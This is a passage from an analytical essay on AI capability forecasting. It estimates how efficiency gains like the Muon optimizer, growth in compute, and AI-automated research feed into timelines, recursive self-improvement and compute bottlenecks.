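If Muon's 1.08-fold gain came on top of these rates, it would bring the dates in the first row forward by less than a month. The assumed yearly rate matters far more. Scher's median catch-up rate of 16 times a year would shorten the wait at constant FLOPs to 1.2 years, but his data probably include some models that benefited from distillation.

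In the slowest case, if the leader's training compute meanwhile kept growing fivefold each year until early 2030, the leader would be using almost 150 times as many FLOPs as today. The follower would have reached the 2026 frontier, but the leader's compute advantage would have grown from 30-fold to about 4,400-fold.

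## Putting training efficiency into a capability forecast

Many people who forecast AI capabilities estimate how much effective compute a future capability will take, then work out when the leading developers will have that much. A better training method brings that date forward, but how far depends on how fast effective compute is already growing.

### A one-time gain in months

The earlier formula for converting a one-time gain g into months of efficiency progress also works for effective compute. If effective compute grows R times a year, developers reach any given level earlier by

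12 · ln g / ln R months

The gain moves every later level forward by the same number of months. Training compute grows 5 times a year, so R is 15 if efficiency grows 3 times a year and 50 if it grows 10 times, two values from the defensible range for the frontier:

| Muon's gain | R = 15 | R = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92 (as first reported) | 2.9 months | 2.0 months |
| 1.12 (all of training, in GPU-hours) | 0.50 months | 0.35 months |
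| 1.08 (the same, after overlap with other methods) | 0.34 months | 0.24 months |

These values are smaller than the months of efficiency progress calculated earlier because effective compute also grows through larger training runs. The original claim would have moved a forecast by almost three months, while the corrected gain moves it by about two weeks, or ten days after discounting for overlap. No forecast of AI capabilities is accurate to two weeks, so a forecaster can leave Muon out.

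The formula assumes that the gain is the same for runs of every size and that the leading developers have not yet adopted the method. A one-time gain is also worth more months when training compute and efficiency are growing slowly. If training compute only doubled each year and efficiency tripled, R would be 6 and a gain of 1.12 would be worth 0.76 months.

### A lasting change of rate

A change in the yearly growth rate works differently, because its effect builds up. The table gives the time effective compute needs to grow a thousandfold, which is ln 1,000 / ln R years:

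| Growth of training compute | Growth of efficiency | R | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 3 times a year | 15 | 2.55 years |
| 5 times a year | 4 times a year | 20 | 2.31 years |
| 2 times a year | 3 times a year | 6 | 3.86 years |

If efficiency grows 4x a year instead of 3x, a thousandfold rise in effective compute arrives 2.9 months sooner, about the same saving as from a one-time 1.92x efficiency gain. A millionfold rise arrives 5.9 months sooner, while the one-time gain still saves only 2.9 months. If compute grows 2x a year instead of 5x, the thousandfold rise arrives almost 16 months later, a delay about 30 times as long as the half month Muon saves.

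A new optimizer therefore matters to a long forecast mainly if it is a sign that developers are finding improvements faster than before. Suppose they found one extra efficiency gain of 1.12 times every month, and these gains multiplied fully. Efficiency would then grow by a further factor of 1.12^12, or 3.9, each year, and the thousandfold rise would take 1.7 years instead of 2.55.

### Counting a gain twice

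An assumption that efficiency triples each year already includes gains from improvements like Muon, so multiplying by Muon's 1.12 in the year developers adopt it (3 × 1.12 = 3.36) counts Muon twice. If efficiency triples in that year, Muon contributes a factor of 1.12 and everything else contributes 2.68. On a logarithmic scale, Muon accounts for about a tenth of the year's progress.

The mistake is harder to see when the trend comes from older data. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7 times a year covers models up to 2023, so it can't include Muon. But extending that trend to 2026 assumes that developers will keep finding improvements at the usual pace, and Muon is one of those improvements.

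A forecaster should add a method separately if they build the yearly rate from a list of individual methods instead of a measured trend, or if the method's gain is so large that nothing like it occurred in the period behind the trend. Muon's gain of 1.12 is far too small to meet the second condition.

### If growth in compute slows

The 3.86 years in the table assume that efficiency keeps tripling each year after compute growth slows. This may be too optimistic.

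A slowdown in compute growth is quite possible. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that larger data centers take longer to plan and build. It gave typical lead times of one to two years for a data center like xAI's Colossus and one to three years for one about ten times as large. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, compared with 5 for the compute used in the largest training runs. Developers can close that gap only for a while, by using a larger share of the available chips for one run or by training for longer.

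Efficiency growth would probably slow too, because part of the measured growth came from running old inventions at larger scale. Forethought calculated the size of this effect from an early version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. With the historical growth in compute, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling every 7 months (about 3.3x a year). With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months (about 1.9x a year).

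If training compute stopped growing and efficiency still tripled every year, a thousandfold rise in effective compute would take 6.3 years. At 1.9 times a year, it would take almost 11 years. Even 1.9 may be too high, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, which developers can't make again.

The rate of efficiency growth also matters for policy. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year, a run at the limit would after five years match one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, it would match one that takes 2.5 × 10^25, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. At this slower rate, the limit would be more effective than its designers assumed, and the case for also restricting research on algorithms would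 be weaker.

### Checking against the capability index

If better training methods change the pace of progress, a measure of capabilities should eventually reflect it. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen steadily by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the start of the acceleration to April 2024.

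Both dates are too early for Muon to be the cause, since it set its first speedrun record only in October 2024. Reasoning models are a much better explanation. April 2024 is too early for them as well, but a break date estimated from a few leading models can easily be off by some months.

To judge whether Muon could have left any trace in the index, one needs to convert compute into points. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate from a regression that the index rises by 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. If efficiency has the same effect as compute, the increase from a gain g is

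6.5 · ln g points

This gives 0.7 points for a 1.12x efficiency gain and 4.2 points for the claimed 1.92x gain. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. A 0.7-point effect is too small to detect among differences this size, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose which optimizer they use. A 4.2-point effect would be about as large as the gap between the first and third models, but researchers would still have to separate it from everything else that changed.

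The conversion also provides a rough test of R. The observed rise of 14 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing e^(14/6.5) = 8.6 times a year. With R at 15, the index should rise by 17.6 points a year, and with R at 50, by 25. The record therefore fits the lower estimates of efficiency growth better, but this is weak evidence because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so the regression's figure of 6.5 points may include some of the benefit of better methods. If the true figure were 5.2, R = 15 would fit the record.

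The index can't show why capabilities improved. Reasoning models use much more computation for each answer, which raises their scores without making training more efficient. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the index, on tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

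### How current forecasts use efficiency

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, publishes one of the most detailed forecasts, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, so faster growth in efficiency brings that milestone forward, as in the formula above.

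In the model, AI systems also speed up the research that makes training more efficient. Small changes in the assumptions about this feedback have large effects on the forecast. At its release in December 2025, the model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A major reason was that the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then.

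*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added a forecast based on uplift, the factor by which AI increases what programmers get done. Surveys of Anthropic employees put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. The extra output, uplift minus 1, rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model covered by the later survey, was unusually strong for its date. The project's Daniel Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower. The group expects an uplift of about 20 from an Automated Coder.

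With these values, the result depends heavily on the starting point. If uplift was 4 in March 2026, the extra output has to grow from 3 to 19. At one doubling every 5 months, this takes 13 months, until spring 2027. If employees overestimated the uplift and it was actually 2, it takes 21 months, until the end of 2027. Muon's half month is negligible compared with this eight-month uncertainty.

Extrapolating uplift also avoids having to estimate training efficiency separately, since every improvement in methods affects uplift through better models. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters wrote that a solid trend in uplift would be significantly better evidence than the trend in time horizons. Employee surveys do not yet provide a solid trend. The AI Futures Project nevertheless moved towards earlier dates. According to the title of its November 10, 2026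 update, the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, looks likely to happen in 2027.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, takes a more theoretical approach. Lu's starting point is that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of work, which the paper calls logical compute. How much time and electricity this work takes depends on chips, number formats, architecture and software. If a developer spends the same physical resources every year and efficiency doubles β times a year, the logical compute accumulated after t years is

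C(t) = C₀ · (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β · ln 2))

The distance to the loss floor, relative to its starting value, is then (C(t) / C₀)^(−κ), where κ is the exponent of the scaling law. With Lu's value of 0.063 for κ, ten years of constant spending give the following results:

| Efficiency doublings per year | Distance to the floor after ten years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86% of the original |
| 0.5 (similar to Moore's law, the long trend in computer chips) | 75% |
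| 0.75 (image classifiers, 2012–2019) | 69% |
| 1.58 (efficiency triples each year) | 50% |

Lu concludes that scaling can't continue without repeated doublings of efficiency. The formula shows that constant spending without efficiency gains achieves little. But developers have not kept their spending constant, and larger budgets can replace efficiency gains as long as investors pay for them. The paper proposes a way to interpret scaling laws and contains no new measurements, so a forecaster can't use it to choose β.

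Lu's formula is also awkward to apply to Muon, because it assumes a fixed scaling curve and Muon changes that curve. Lu's β already includes gains from better chips, so a forecaster who combined it with a separate trend in chip performance would count those gains twice.

### When AI systems do the research

So far, the yearly rate has been an input the forecaster chooses. It could rise sharply if AI systems took over the search for better training methods. Better methods would make these systems more capable or more numerous, and they would then find further improvements.

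Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to research effort, r. If doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the amount of research it does each month is proportional to efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. When r is 0.5, each takes twice as long, and the loop fizzles out. At exactly 1, growth stays exponential. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI.

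This calculation assumes complete automation. Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition that also covers the present, when people and AI do research together. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no growth in staff or chips. It would if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which they estimate as the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
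- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI
- the number of ECI points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e

They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first quantity, the return, is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The third is the 6.5 used above, so the second must exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it from 4.7 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by 15%.

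They estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, this is a factor of 4^(1/16) = 1.09 per point. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and programming is only part of research. With a twofold uplift, the increase would be 4% per point.

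The conclusion that there is not yet any self-sustaining acceleration depends strongly on the assumed growth in efficiency. If efficiency grows 10 times a year, as Anson Ho guesses, while research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

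Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who helped write the paper, published their own conclusions in a note for METR (2026). They call the calibration a very loose first draft. They are least certain about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares the strength of the self-improvement feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for example because spending is rising, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The steady gain of 14 points a year on the ECI is therefore compatible with a number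 above or below 1.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a second feedback loop, in which AI raises economic output and the additional output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. This result follows from the model's equations and the chosen settings, and real growth would run into some limit first.

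### What AI agents have found so far

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports results from a test the company runs on every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

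The 52 measures how much faster a program does the same training, not a compute-equivalent gain like Muon's, and much of it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. DeepSeek-V3's training run already used about 33% of its chips' peak speed, so rewriting the code could have made the same calculation at most about 3 times as fast on the same chips. The comparison between models is still informative because they all started from the same code.

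Other tests come closer to what Muon's inventors did:

- On the optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun, Prime Intellect's agents beat the best human result by 2%.
- In a test called autoresearch, an agent made roughly 700 attempts to improve the training of a small model. According to bhavsarpratik, in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 20 of the changes survived and together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. They also worked on a model twice as deep.
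- Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve discovered algorithmic improvements for language models.

An 11% cut in training time is a speedup of 1.12, which happens to match Muon's corrected gain for all of training. But the 11% figure comes from a much smaller model, and the account is second-hand. A gain that holds when the model's depth is doubled has passed only the first of the tests described earlier for large models.

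These results show that agents can find many small improvements when they can use a clear score to check whether a change worked. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work of this kind, such as making programs faster, and less with new architectures, which are expensive to test. By Amdahl's law, if agents made half of the training work 10 times as efficient, the whole would become only 1.8 times as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down unless agents also learned to improve the other half.

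Agents are getting better at the parts of research that are harder to measure, but they still lag behind human researchers. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

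In another Anthropic experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and small-scale optimizer results are hard to trust for the same reason.

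### The compute bottleneck

Automated researchers could be held back by a lack of compute for larger training runs. Most estimates of r are based on the assumption that research effort produced all past growth in efficiency. If much of that growth came from larger training runs, the estimates are too high. Suppose research effort and efficiency both tripled each year, which gives r = 1. If efficiency would have grown only 1.9 times a year at constant compute, as in Forethought's calculation, r is only ln 1.9 / ln 3 = 0.58. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.6 times as long as the one before, so the feedback loop slows down.

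Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 100, because the better algorithms have no effect until developers have the compute to take advantage of them.

Experiments need compute too. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, so researchers have to test them in large runs. A million automated researchers with the same number of chips would mostly wait for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether AI companies can replace experimental compute with more research labor. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call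 the findings inconclusive.

There are several replies to the bottleneck argument:

- Automated researchers might find many improvements that work equally well at every scale, or a few very large ones. Anson Ho thinks this is hard, since people would otherwise have found them already, but he doesn't exclude it for much more capable researchers.
- Data may matter more than algorithms. If better practice tasks for reinforcement learning drive progress, AI systems could produce those tasks without larger training runs, although gains from data could depend on scale as well.
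- The past may be a poor guide. Forethought suggests that each level of compute makes new algorithms worth using, so a loop that starts at a much higher level than today's could have far more to find.

The last reply also implies that scale-dependent gains become easier to discover as compute grows. A threefold saving in a small experiment might go unnoticed, but a hundredfold saving in a large one would be obvious even if the programmers implemented the algorithm badly. So a plan to keep enlarging training runs while slowing algorithms research would probably fail.

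Ho considers an intelligence explosion driven by software alone less likely since looking into scale-dependent gains. He still gives about a 15% chance that efficiency will improve 100,000-fold in a single year once AI has automated the research. The argument from scale-dependent gains makes such an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the slopes it relies on come from very small models and cover only pretraining.

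The likelihood of a large change in the growth rate matters most for a forecast. In an August 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 8%. If this means the logarithmic growth rate triples, a thousandfold rise would take about 10 months instead of 2.55 years.

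### Limits to parallel research

Even with enough chips, many researchers may not be able to work productively on the same problem at once. If two teams discover the same algorithm, for example, they have produced no more than one team would have. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual models ignore this. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

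Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives two reasons why AI research is hard to divide. First, many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and the steps of a training run must happen in order. Second, researchers have to share results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model may be easier to coordinate than people, but they tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

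In Trammell's model, progress depends on the scarcer of two things: research effort, or the technology for dividing it up. Software that coordinates teams of agents is an example of such technology. There are three possible outcomes after full automation:

- If the technology for dividing research improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
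- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, without continued acceleration.

The third case would still change a forecast a great deal. If automation raised efficiency growth from 3x to 10x a year and training compute kept growing 5x a year, a thousandfold rise in effective compute would take 1.8 years instead of 2.55.

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as NanoGPT training, for the same length of time, and measuring the group size at which additional agents stop helping. For example, running the speedrun's optimizer track with 2, 20 and 200 agents would measure how much faster a larger group finds gains like Muon's, though only on a 124-million-parameter model.
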